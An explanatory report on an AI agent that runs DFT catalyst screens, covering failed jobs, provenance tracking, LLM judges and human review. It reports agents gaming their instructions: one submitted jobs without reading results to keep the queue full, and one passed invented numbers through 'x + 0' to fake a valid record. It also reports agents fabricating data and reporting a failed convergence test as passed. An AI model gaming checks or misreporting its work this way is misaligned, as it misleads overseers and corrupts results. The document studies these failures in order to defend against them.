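DREAMS-OER marks structural anomalies as failures. If a result is merely unexpected, the agent accepts it during the run and criticizes it later in the report.

There are good reasons for this rule. A screen is meant to find unusual materials, and an agent that doubted every unusual value might discard the best materials or change settings until their values looked normal. Stopping for each surprising result would also delay the jobs that depend on that result. When it writes the report, the agent has more results to compare the surprising values with.

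Unread results and missing jobs are a problem because the agent uses each result to choose the next calculation. In an example from the University of Michigan, the literature pointed to iridium and ruthenium, and a compound of yttrium and iridium did exceptionally well in an early test. The agent planned to improve on it but found few related compounds in GNoME. It reasoned from the periodic table that scandium might replace yttrium, tested a scandium compound, and recorded that the hypothesis had failed.

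Nothing suggests that the yttrium value was wrong, but if it had been, the agent would probably have taken the same steps. The poor scandium result would then have been the first warning, because similar compounds usually behave similarly. But an agent that trusts the yttrium value will conclude only that scandium doesn't work.

A false negative is harder to correct than a false positive. If a good material gets a poor value, the agent may abandon its whole family, and no later result will contradict that decision. A review at the end of the campaign can remove a false positive from the ranking, but it can't supply calculations the agent never ran. Wang's résumé mentions a "too credulous" failure that is "now being addressed", which may refer to this problem.

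A compromise would be for the agent to accept the value provisionally but repeat the calculation before using it to redirect the search. The repeat should start from a different position or magnetic state, since an identical run would probably reproduce the error. This check takes a few jobs, far fewer than calculations on a series of follow-up materials would, and the agent can work on other candidates in the meantime. The agent should also run this check before abandoning a promising family of materials because of one value.

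Treating structural anomalies as failures can also change a screen's outcome considerably. Chatterjee and colleagues took 491 oxide surfaces with values for all three intermediates and discarded those on which OH or OOH had broken apart or become badly distorted, leaving 187. The share that looked as good as the best known catalysts, within the uncertainty, rose from 34 to 47 percent. Readers need to know how many surfaces the filter removed to interpret such a percentage.

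### How the agent filled the queue

Computing time goes to waste when the cluster has no jobs waiting, so the developers told an early version of DREAMS-OER to keep the queue full. This appeared to work until they read the agent's history and found that it had been submitting jobs without reading the results or advancing the study.

Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies the instruction as written but not its purpose. The number of queued jobs was a convenient measure of progress, but the agent could raise it without making progress. The campaign would have looked busy and healthy to anyone watching only the queue. The developers have not published how many results went unread.

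Unread results distort a ranking in the same way as failed jobs, because the value is missing in both cases. But someone can still recover an unread result from the files.

### The gate on waiting

The developers replaced the instruction with a gate, a check that must pass before the agent can use the tool that pauses it while jobs run.

1. When a job finishes, the harness flags its candidate as needing an update.
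2. If the agent asks to wait, code checks whether the latest decision record for each candidate covers all its newly finished jobs. If not, the code refuses the request and names the jobs and candidates that the agent skipped.
3. The agent has to open the candidate's previous record, which unlocks writing.
4. It writes a new record with four parts: a summary of what the results mean for the candidate and its hypothesis, the numbers of the jobs behind the summary, a decision from a fixed list (such as "abandon", "run more OH sites" or "enough"), and a plan for the next calculations. The code rejects contradictory decisions.
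5. Saving the record locks writing again. Earlier records stay in the log, so the agent can't overwrite them or add several updates without rereading.
6. Once every finished job has a decision, an optional check requires a minimum number of pending jobs. The supervising agent sets this minimum and can waive it near the end, when new jobs would not finish in time.
7. If both checks pass, the agent may wait.

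When the queue runs low, the harness also lists useful calculations the agent has forgotten to submit, such as a surface calculation for a relaxed crystal or an OH calculation to follow up a promising oxygen value.

Some jobs belong to a batch that tries several magnetic states or starting positions for OH. The agent records a decision only after every job in the batch has ended, and it needs to cite only one of those jobs to cover them all.

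### What the gate cannot ensure

The gate confirms that a record exists and cites the right jobs, but not that the agent understood the results. An agent could write "binding too weak, abandon" for every candidate and pass. Even an honest summary may not help, because agents sometimes state a contradiction and continue anyway, as one did with the ester in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues.

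The rule for batches also lets the gate pass when the agent reads and cites only one job. If a batch tries several magnetic states to find the one with the lowest energy, an agent that reads only one job may use the wrong state.

The gate also applies only when the agent wants to wait, so, as described, it doesn't stop the agent from submitting more jobs before it has read the finished ones. The optional minimum reintroduces a target for the queue, although the agent now has to deal with its results first.

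The University of Michigan describes the gate as under development and does not compare runs with and without it. A person could test the gate by reading twenty randomly chosen decision records next to the output files. If several summaries would fit any candidate equally well, the agent is probably writing them to get past the gate.

### The gaps in the development runs

Of 56 oxygen jobs in the development runs, 20 (36 percent) failed or were unrecoverable, which is within the range that Zitnick and colleagues give for such relaxations. Bulk crystals are easier to relax. In *MC3D* (Huber, Minotakis and colleagues, 2025), a fixed workflow tried to relax 38,739 of them, and 14.5 percent failed despite automatic restarts. By contrast, *LatticeMind* cites a screen of metal-containing molecules in which only 22 percent of 6,336 relaxations succeeded.

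The candidate with the best oxygen value had all its OH jobs fail, so its overpotential is unknown. Suppose its G(O) was 2.5 eV, the value in the earlier example. With the scaling relation, and over the range considered here,

overpotential = 0.37 V + |G(OH) − 0.9 eV| ÷ electron charge

If G(OH) is 0.9 eV, the material is as good as the relation allows, but at 0.4 or 1.4 eV its overpotential is 0.87 V, which is poor. Any G(O) from 1.72 to 3.20 eV gives the minimum overpotential of 0.37 V if G(OH) is 1.6 eV lower. A good oxygen value is therefore a reason to calculate OH, but is weak evidence about the catalyst by itself.

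If an agent estimated the missing value from the usual relation between O and OH, it would be assuming that the material is ordinary, which is what the screen is supposed to find out. The failures would also reveal something about the surface if OH lost its hydrogen on every site, but not if the program crashed. The University of Michigan doesn't say which happened.

The agent sampled only one or two terminations per candidate and one to three sites on each. It chose terminations by a rule of thumb based on how many neighbours the surface atoms have, without calculating which surface is most stable. In the data of Chatterjee and colleagues, the energies of oxygen-containing adsorbates typically varied by 0.4 to 0.7 eV across calculations on the same crystal cut in the same direction, because termination, coverage and site differed. With so few samples, a candidate's rank may depend on which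 sites the agent happened to try.

The runs covered only 30 candidates, and some elements were much better represented than others. They can show how the agent works but are too small to identify promising families of materials.

### Why failed jobs bias a ranking

Whether a job fails depends on the material, and sometimes on the property that makes it a good catalyst, so a screen can lose good and bad candidates at different rates.

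In *Machine Learning Models Predict Calculation Outcomes*, Duan, Nandy and colleagues (2022) studied 1,653 candidate catalysts for turning methane into methanol, each a molecule built around one manganese or iron atom. Relaxations of the three intermediates each succeeded 60 to 83 percent of the time, but all three succeeded for only 33 percent of the candidates. They note that the unpaired electrons that help make such metals reactive also often lead calculations to the wrong structure or electronic state. Slabs behave differently from single molecules, but many oxide catalysts also contain metals with unpaired electrons.

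The causes of failure also differed between intermediates. Most failures were electronic for the two intermediates with O or OH on the metal, but geometric for bound methanol. Success with one intermediate therefore doesn't guarantee success with another.

This invented example shows how such failures can affect a ranking. A screen covers 100 magnetic and 100 non-magnetic oxides and needs both an O and an OH value for each. For simplicity, the two calculations fail independently.

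| | Magnetic | Non-magnetic |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 |
| Good catalysts among them | 20 | 5 |
| Success rate of each calculation | 50% | 90% |
| Candidates with both values | 25 | 81 |
| Good catalysts left in the ranking | 5 | 4 |

The magnetic group contains four times as many good catalysts as the other group, but almost the same number from each reach the ranking. An agent that decides where to search next by counting hits would divide its effort about equally between the two groups.

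Dividing the hits by the number of complete candidates gives 20 and 5 percent, which restores the true difference. But this works only if good and poor candidates in a group fail equally often. If calculations on the good magnetic oxides succeed only 30 percent of the time, about two of the 20 remain and the group's apparent hit rate falls to 8 percent. No one could detect this error from the finished jobs alone.

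Failed jobs also affect candidates that stay in the ranking. If the job for a material's strongest-binding site fails, the material seems to bind more weakly than it does.

Some calculations report convergence in the wrong electronic state, so counting failed jobs misses them. *Detecting False Self-Consistency in Density-Functional Calculations* (Sotoudeh, 2026) recomputed 343 magnetic oxides from the Materials Project. Only four visibly failed to converge, but 57 of the other 339 (16.8 percent) dropped to a lower energy when a different algorithm continued from the same electron states, nine of them by more than 0.5 eV. The rate was 63 percent for compounds containing cobalt, 34 percent for vanadium, and 5 to 6 percent for manganese or nickel.

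These were bulk crystals, and Sotoudeh started them all with their magnetic moments aligned, so the rates may not apply to slabs or other starting states. The rates also don't prove that the chemistry causes the failures. But DREAMS-OER, which Wang says runs on VASP, uses the Materials Project's standard settings, and Sotoudeh used a modified version of them. Cobalt oxides in such a screen are therefore worth the extra test, which in VASP means restarting the calculation with ALGO=All and flagging the result if the energy falls by more than ten times the tolerance. The test typically takes about as long as the original calculation. Restarting with unchanged settings is faster but missed 41 of 56 bad cases.

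### The tally a campaign should keep

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a reporting standard for randomised trials, includes a diagram that follows participants from enrolment to analysis. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that people excluded after being assigned to a treatment are unlikely to represent everyone in the trial.

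A screen can account for its jobs in a similar way. The numbers below are for an invented campaign with 40 candidates and three sites each.

| | O jobs | OH jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 120 | 120 |
| Not submitted, out of time | 6 | 42 |
| Submitted | 114 | 78 |
| Failed | 28 | 21 |
| Finished | 86 | 57 |
| Excluded, adsorbate broke apart | 0 | 9 |
| Excluded, adsorbate detached | 1 | 2 |
| Excluded, surface rebuilt | 5 | 4 |
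| Finished but unread | 0 | 1 |
| Analyzed | 80 | 41 |

Of the submitted OH jobs, 27 percent failed, but only 41 of the 120 planned jobs (34 percent) contributed to the ranking, mostly because the agent ran out of time. The failure rate alone does not show this. The published figures for the oxygen jobs of DREAMS-OER include only the numbers submitted and failed.

Code should fill in the table from the cluster's records and the experiment log, because an agent that has forgotten a job will also leave it out of its own count. Every planned job must fall into exactly one category, so that the rows add up. The plan must be written before there are any results. *LatticeMind* writes such a plan for each project, listing the required stages, files and dependencies, and code checks the inputs against it before any DFT runs. Checking the inputs first also prevents some failures. In a test on 23 cases,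 the full system solved all of them, while a version that repaired errors only after a failed run solved 71 percent.

The user should also split the tally by adsorbate and by family of materials. In one campaign by *Autocata*, 89 percent of the generated structures passed the validity checks overall, but the share ranged from 70 percent for hydrogen to 98 percent for carbon monoxide. Huber and colleagues break down their failures by the number of elements and atoms in each crystal. They also count the structures they removed beforehand, including 244,962 with partly occupied atomic positions and 197,105 duplicates.

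Finally, the tally should show how many candidates have every value the ranking needs. The others belong in a separate list, sorted by how good they could still be given the values they have. The DREAMS-OER candidate with the best oxygen value would be near the top of that list, so its OH jobs would be among the first to repeat.

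## Tracing each reported number to a calculation

A complete tally of jobs shows which calculations ran, but not whether the numbers in the agent's report came from them. A language model may copy a number from a log, reproduce it from training data or make it up, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. The reader also needs the number's provenance, the record of which calculation produced it and with which settings and inputs.

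### How a number without a source gets into a report

The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* lists five failures that recurred in an early version of DREAMS. The examples here are invented.

- Invented final results: the report gives an adsorption energy that no job calculated.
- Invented inputs: the agent makes up a lattice constant that a later step needs. The later step then runs normally, so the final number comes from a real calculation on the wrong crystal.
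- Mental arithmetic: the agent subtracts the energies itself instead of calling a tool, and writes −1.40 eV where the answer is −1.50.
- Overridden tools: a convergence test fails, and the agent reports that it passed.
- Stale values: the agent repeats the slab calculations with a higher cutoff but still reports the adsorption energy from the old ones.

How often agents conceal invented data seems to depend on whether they may report a failure. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which seven models received tasks with empty or insufficient data. When the instructions forbade reporting a failure, the models made up data in 57 percent of runs and did not disclose it in 21 percent. When they could report a failure, undisclosed inventions fell to 3 percent, but made-up data still appeared in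 56 percent. Letting an agent return "unresolved" may do more to prevent concealment than invention. These rates come from tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and fabrication was rare in MDGYM, where the tasks were solvable.

Unsupported numbers are more often real values reported in the wrong place than invented ones. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled by hand 256 numbers from papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They found 53 results without proper support, 47 of which appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, quantity or run. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. In a catalyst screen, an agent might similarly report the oxygen energy as the OH energy, or one surface's value as another's.

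When the output is long, agents can also fail to report a correct value they have calculated. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence (2026)*, agents ran PHREEQC, a program for water chemistry whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. They calculated the right value about as often when the harness saved the reports to files, which they read through an outline, as when it pasted the output into the conversation. But they gave that value as their answer less often when the reports were in files. Agents may also copy known values for materials in a screen, as some did in AutoMat.

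### How DREAMS ties each value to its source

Wang and colleagues have since added a system to DREAMS that checks values while the agent works and again in the report.

1. For every tool call, the agent states which study the call belongs to and gives a reason for each parameter.
2. When the tool finishes, code stores the result under a unique identifier. Only a tool call can create a stored result, and the agent can't overwrite it. The record includes the value, the tool, all settings, the stated reasons and the identifiers of the earlier results it used.
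3. A person marks the parameters that most affect the answer as sensitive. To set one of these, the agent has to cite the stored result it came from. Code checks that this result exists and that its value matches.
4. A separate language model, the judge, assesses each parameter, and another judge checks whether the parameters make sense together. If the agent cites a cutoff test as the source for a k-point mesh, the judge should reject it even if the numbers match.
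5. Every number in the report must cite a stored result. A report judge follows each number back through the results it depends on and checks them again. The supervising agent decides in advance which results the report must contain, so that an inconvenient one can't quietly disappear.

The carbon monoxide example from the section on settings would leave these records:

| Identifier | Tool | Value | Sources |
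|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Cutoff test | 400 eV | The test calculations |
| R2 | DFT, slab with CO | −216.30 eV | R1 for the cutoff |
| R3 | DFT, bare slab | −200.00 eV | R1 for the cutoff |
| R4 | DFT, CO molecule | −14.80 eV | R1 for the cutoff |
| R5 | Subtraction | −1.50 eV | R2, R3, R4 |

If the agent writes −1.40 eV in the report and cites R5, code rejects the claim because the number doesn't match the result stored as R5. If the agent invents an energy for the bare slab, it has no stored result to cite.

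An early version of the agent got around the requirement to trace each number to a calculation by passing an unsupported number *x* through the calculation *x* + 0, which gave the number a valid record. The arithmetic tools now have additional checks. The tool that reads numbers from output files also requires the passage containing the number and checks the number against it.

Finding a reported value in the agent's files is weak evidence by itself, because a long run stores so many numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of reported values to make them certainly wrong, and 88 percent of the altered values still matched some number in the files. A check that searched the files for each reported value accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. The judge therefore has to decide whether the cited result refers to the right quantity.

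An outdated result can also pass the matching test. If the agent repeats the calculation behind R2 with a higher cutoff, the new energy gets its own identifier, but R5 still cites R2 and matches it. A judge may notice this, but code can find it more reliably by following the links forward from the replaced result and marking everything that depends on it as out of date.

The system also depends on the person who marks the sensitive parameters. For a catalyst screen, these parameters should include every setting that changes the energy.

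### Testing the judge

The DREAMS developers tested the judge on 145 cases, 83 of them fake and 62 legitimate. They based the cases on real runs with CO on platinum and a second chemical system. The fakes included numbers with no source, invented values passed through a calculator, settings borrowed from unrelated calculations, and chemically wrong values with a confident explanation. Five models judged every case three times, and the majority verdict counted. Warnings and rejections both counted as flags.

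The text of the University of Michigan paper gives the counts for three of the models, and the counts for the other two fall within the same ranges. The last two columns apply these error rates to an imagined campaign in which 20 of 1,000 numbers are fabricated.

| Judge | Fakes approved (of 83) | Legitimate cases flagged (of 62) | Flags per 1,000 numbers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
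| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 | 178 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 145 | 13% |

If 20 of 1,000 reported numbers were fabricated, Fable 5 would catch 19.3 of them (20 × 80/83) and wrongly flag 15.8 of the sound ones (980 × 1/62). Sonnet 4.6 would catch 19.8 and wrongly flag 158. In the test, 89 percent of Sonnet 4.6's flags were right because more than half of the cases were fabricated. With only 2 percent fabricated, about 11 percent of its flags would be right.

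Sonnet 4.6 approved the fewest fabricated numbers, but it may not be the safest choice. For every 1,000 numbers, it would catch only 0.5 more fabricated ones than Fable 5 and raise 142 more false alarms. A person who finds that eight out of nine flags are wrong will probably start to skim them and may miss the real ones.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If only 2 of 1,000 numbers are fabricated, Fable 5 raises 18 flags and two are right. The share of fakes among the numbers that reach the judge could well be that low, since the matching checks remove the crude fakes first. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it is based on one false alarm in 62 cases. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 percent, in which case fewer than one in five of Fable 5's flags would be right in the original example.

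False alarms also accumulate when a reported number depends on several steps that a model judges. With ten steps and independent errors, Fable 5 would wrongly flag at least one step for 15 percent of sound numbers, and Sonnet 4.6 would do so for 83 percent.

In one run, the judge used 515,887 of 4,990,911 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about 10 percent. Checking adds many more tokens than the judge itself uses, as the 13-fold rise in input text in the CO benchmark shows. The agent also has to write out its reasons, respond to rejections and run tests that the unchecked version skipped.

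### How far the test generalizes

The developers wrote the fakes themselves and used the same cases to tune the judge and to score it. They kept a change to its rules only if it fixed the cases it targeted without causing errors on the clean ones. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the judge would do on new cases. When the judge disagreed with the intended answer, the developers read the case by hand and often concluded that the case was flawed. They may have been right, but such corrections tend to raise the score.

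The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute error rates, since all five models judged the same cases. The error rates may not hold for other chemistry, other software or kinds of fabrication that the developers didn't think of.

Detection was less reliable for errors that agents made without being prompted to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the numbers they had labelled, along with the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's files. The model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers (36 percent), whereas the DREAMS judges accepted 1 to 8 percent of the fakes. Its task was probably harder, because it had to work out the source from fragments, while the DREAMS judges were given a declared source with its settings and reasons. At a miss rate of 36 percent, about 7 of the 20 fabricated numbers in the example would go undetected.

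Zhou ran a related test on analysis code. Eight models reviewed 47 planted defects that had passed automatic checks, along with 69 changes without planted defects. They caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the other changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects but also rejected the most changes without planted defects, although most of the objections were about real weaknesses. Because results vary so much between models, a research group should test its judge on its own records. It can plant a few dozen fakes in them, ideally written by someone who has not seen the judge's rules.

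### Letting fixed code handle the numbers

In DREAMS, the language model passes numbers from step to step and the system checks them. El Agente Potente avoids most of these transfers. In its structured mode, the language model only plans, while fixed Python code runs the calculations, moves results between steps and writes the final table, so the model never has to copy an energy. If a step fails, the code records the failure with the other results, so the table has no unexplained gap that someone might fill with a guess. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities (2026)* recommends the same division between model and code for analysing experimental data.

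Aspuru-Guzik tested this mode on 500 crystals, calculating the stiffness and heat capacity of each five times. The results agreed almost exactly with those of a hand-written script. The calculations occasionally failed for only one crystal, and they did so with the script as well.

Another test compared El Agente Potente with Claude Code, which was given written instructions for atomistic simulations. Each system ran five simulations of how much carbon dioxide the porous material HKUST-1 takes up. El Agente Potente gave 1.88 ± 0.12 millimoles per gram and Claude Code 1.25 ± 0.57. Claude Code built a new workflow each time, and only one of its five runs relaxed the material first. The two systems used different learned potentials and sampling methods, so the averages don't show which is more accurate, but El Agente Potente was clearly more consistent. Experiments give 4.1 to 4.2 millimoles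 per gram, more than twice El Agente Potente's average. The simulations were short, and repeating them the same way could not reveal the discrepancy with experiment.

The protection is weaker in the system's coding mode, where an agent writes its own Python script. The script calls the tested functions where they exist, but it can also contain numbers the agent typed in. These scripts need the same checks as any other agent's work.

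Zhou restricts reported numbers more tightly. A number may enter a report only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved tool or in the user's request, or if the agent gives its location in a cited paper. In one run, an agent calculated two missing values with code outside the approved tools, so the final report listed both as "not measured". That calculation had skipped a necessary correction, but the rule can also exclude correct results. It would exclude results from an agent that replaces a prescribed package with its own code, as one did in the defect study by Yuan and colleagues. The software also doesn't check numbers cited from papers against the papers' text.

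### AiiDA and other provenance systems

Fixed workflows have had automatic provenance for years. Huber, Zoupanos and colleagues (2020), in *AiiDA 1.0, a scalable computational infrastructure for automated reproducible workflows*, describe a widely used system that records every calculation as it runs. AiiDA stores each calculation and each piece of data as a node in a database, and links calculations to their inputs and outputs. Nobody can change the content of a stored node. Each piece of data can be created by at most one calculation, and never by a workflow, which only coordinates calculations. A user can therefore trace an energy back to the exact structure and settings used to calculate it. *Novel fast Li-ion conductors for solid-state electrolytes from first-principles* (2026) used AiiDA for every calculation in a screen for battery materials.

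AiiDA doesn't prevent an agent from inventing an input, because it accepts data that no calculation created, such as a starting structure supplied by a user. If an agent enters a made-up lattice constant, AiiDA stores it like any other input, and everything calculated from it has a complete history. But a query can list all the values that no calculation created, so a person has far fewer values to check.

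AiiDA also records only what happens inside it, so an agent can still write a different number in its report. One solution is for the agent to write an identifier in its draft in place of each number, and for code to insert the values. The agent could still choose the wrong identifier, but it couldn't misquote or invent a value.

A record of calculations alone doesn't show why the agent chose a setting. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends a general provenance standard to record prompts, model responses and agent decisions in the same graph as the calculations. In its example, a language model picks the control settings for each layer made by a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A user can trace a bad layer back to the prompt behind the decision and find the later layers that decision affected.

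Work on connecting agents to AiiDA has also begun. AiiDA (2026) describes an interface in which agents can act only through tools that check their inputs. A scientist sees and confirms the parameters before any job goes to the cluster.

### Checking a report after the fact

Many reports lack such records, but a reader who has the agent's files can still check some of the numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for each reported number in the result files and compares the words around it in both places. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values, and certifies the number only if the surrounding words are similar enough and no altered value matches equally well. Of 85 numbers it certified, 78 had the right source.

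The program certifies only about a third of the numbers that have a proper source, so most of the numbers it leaves uncertified have a proper source too and aren't false. Combining the program with a language model helps to sort them. Of the 52 numbers that both the program and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted, 51 had the right source.

A simpler check is to confirm that the calculations took place. The audit by Liu and colleagues requires that Quantum ESPRESSO ran, that every required calculation has a completion marker, that the run took a plausible amount of time and that the agent had no network access. The completion markers matter because a curve that needs seven calculations can look accurate enough when only three have finished. The audit doesn't trace individual numbers to outputs, so it would miss a real energy that the agent assigned to the wrong surface.

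### A traceable number can still be wrong

Wang and colleagues state that their checks do not establish that a result is physically correct. In their CO benchmark, every essential step succeeded, but the calculation still favoured the wrong site.

In an even clearer example, Aspuru-Guzik had El Agente Potente calculate a reaction in which a hydrogen atom and an OH group on an iron surface combine into water. According to published DFT results, the reaction takes up 0.85 eV. The learned potential MACE-OC20 gave 0.53 eV, but MACE-OMAT gave −2.28 eV, which would make an unfavourable reaction appear strongly favourable. Both calculations used the same starting structures and procedure, and both numbers have a clear source. Comparing the energy barriers would not have exposed the problem, since the two potentials were about equally far from the DFT barrier.

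The +U fault described earlier may be responsible. It makes oxygen bind too weakly to iron, so removing OH from the surface as water would look too favourable. A provenance record would show which potential produced the number, but someone would still have to know that this potential is unreliable for oxygen on iron.

An approved tool can also be faulty. In Zhou's astrophysics pipeline, a function that people had written and trusted contained an indexing error that dropped one of the telescope's three detector units from the data. It also combined the uncertainties incorrectly. Numbers from this function satisfied the provenance rule because they came from an approved tool, and a person had to report the errors. Once someone finds such a fault, the provenance record shows which results depend on the tool, so the group can recalculate only those.

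## Review by people and by other agents

Even with good records and automatic checks, people still have to answer some questions, such as whether a relaxed structure makes chemical sense. A screen with 1,000 calculations raises more of these questions than anyone can answer, so reviewers have to choose what to look at.

### What to review first

A reviewer should start with every candidate on the shortlist, because errors are concentrated at the top of a ranking and someone may try to make these materials. The reviewer should then check excluded and repaired jobs that could change the shortlist, such as a repaired calculation behind a shortlisted energy, a failed job on a material's strongest-binding site, or a material that a filter removed despite one excellent value. The remaining time should go to a random sample of everything else, to estimate how common errors are in the unread results.

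In a hypothetical campaign, a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of 20 shortlisted candidates, 10 minutes on each of 40 excluded or repaired jobs, and 5 minutes on each of 60 randomly chosen calculations. The review takes about 22 hours, or three working days, and a laboratory could easily spend longer than that on a single false hit.

For each shortlisted candidate, the reviewer should open the files themselves and not rely on the agent's summary.

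| What to open | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Relaxed structure, from the side and from above, next to the starting one | The molecule is intact, attached and the right way up, and the surface atoms are still in place |
| Convergence record | Both loops finished; if the agent restarted the job, what it changed |
| Magnetic state | The final moments resemble those of the bare slab and of related surfaces |
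| References | The bare slab has the same termination and settings, and the gas reference is the one the target range assumes |
| Independent rerun | A new calculation gives the same energy within the screen's tolerance |

The rerun takes the most computing time and only helps if it is independent. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a procedure for checking AI-produced results in which every tool has to work from the original written claim, not from another tool's code. Otherwise one misreading spreads to all the tools, and their agreement is not evidence that the result is correct. For a catalyst, whoever does the rerun should receive the names of the material, surface and adsorbate and the agreed settings, but not the first agent's input files, and should start the adsorbate from a different position.

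### A physical check by hand

Wang and colleagues checked the DREAMS agent's result for carbon monoxide on platinum by measuring the carbon–oxygen bond lengths and counting the electrons the molecule had gained from the metal. They counted the electrons with Bader analysis, which divides the electron density among the atoms. The gained electrons weaken the carbon–oxygen bond, so it should be longer at sites where the molecule gains more of them.

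| Functional | Bond in free CO (Å) | Bond on top (Å) | Bond in the hollow (Å) | Electrons gained on top | Electrons gained in the hollow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| PBE | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BEEF-vdW | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As expected, all three functionals give a longer bond on the surface than in the free molecule, and the longest bond in the hollow, where the molecule gains the most electrons.

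A reviewer can make the same checks on any shortlisted candidate. The bond lengths are already in the relaxed structure, and the charge analysis needs only the electron density from the finished calculation. It is better to check both. With PBE, for example, CO on top of a platinum atom gains only 0.03 electrons, so its charge alone would hardly distinguish it from a molecule that has drifted away.

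The check shows that the energy, structure and electron density are consistent with each other, but it can't show that the functional is right. In this case, it supports the site that experiments contradict.

### What a clean random sample shows

Suppose a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen calculations and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all calculations were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is 4.9 percent, so the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 5 percent. For a sample of *n* calculations without errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 calculations without errors. If the sample of 60 contains one error, the limit rises to 7.7 percent.

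Finding no errors in a random sample is weak evidence that the top-ranked candidates are correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, a random sample of 60 would miss all 30 faulty ones about 15 percent of the time, and on average it would include only one of the roughly 19 candidates above the cutoff. Errors confined to one family of materials are also easy to miss. If the family makes up a tenth of the screen, the sample will contain about six of its members, and finding no errors in those six can't rule out an error rate of 39 percent.

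The arithmetic also holds only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample, which is unrealistic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript. At that rate, finding no errors in 60 calculations would show only that the error rate is below 15 to 20 percent.

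A group can estimate what share of errors its reviewer catches by having a colleague plant ten faulty calculations among those under review. If the reviewer finds seven, the 5 percent upper limit on the error rate rises to about 7 percent (5 divided by 0.7). Ten planted errors give only a crude estimate, but it is better than assuming the reviewer catches every error.

Code should draw the sample of calculations for review after the screening campaign ends, because an agent that chooses which of its own calculations to show may pick the tidy ones.

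### How well people catch errors when AI is involved

The best experiment on this question comes from social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published paper, find errors in its code or data, and suggest further tests of its conclusions. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code.

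| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. In later group interviews, participants described growing tired of prompting and dealing with an overconfident model.

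The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the AI-led teams' results are weak evidence about current agents. The drop among AI-assisted teams may persist with newer models if it came from people looking less carefully once they had help, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason. These teams were also checking other people's code, not an agent's work.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured over-reliance more directly. When people saw a model's suggestions for questions on which it had low confidence, they adopted 77 percent of the correct suggestions and 61 percent of the incorrect ones. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. A reviewer of a screen could similarly look at the relaxed structure and write down a verdict before seeing the energy or the agent's comments.

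*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested emissions figures from company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. Marking a candidate as unresolved should therefore take no more effort than approving it.

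Specialists may do better than these numbers suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all had experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. A computational chemist reviewing a catalyst is more like the experts than the paid workers, at least for the first few dozen structures.

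Even people who know the work get tired of reviewing it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect.

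Long use of automation can also erode the skills reviewers need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to agents. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Still, a student who has never set up a slab calculation will struggle to judge an agent's, so reviewers should run some calculations themselves.

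### What agents miss as reviewers

Agents can read every log without tiring, but they may miss steps that were left out. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with 100 planted errors. All the systems had trouble with omissions, and all missed the same seven errors. A catalyst screen might omit a spin treatment or fail to test a magnetic state. Fixed code can catch many of these omissions by comparing each calculation with a list of required steps.

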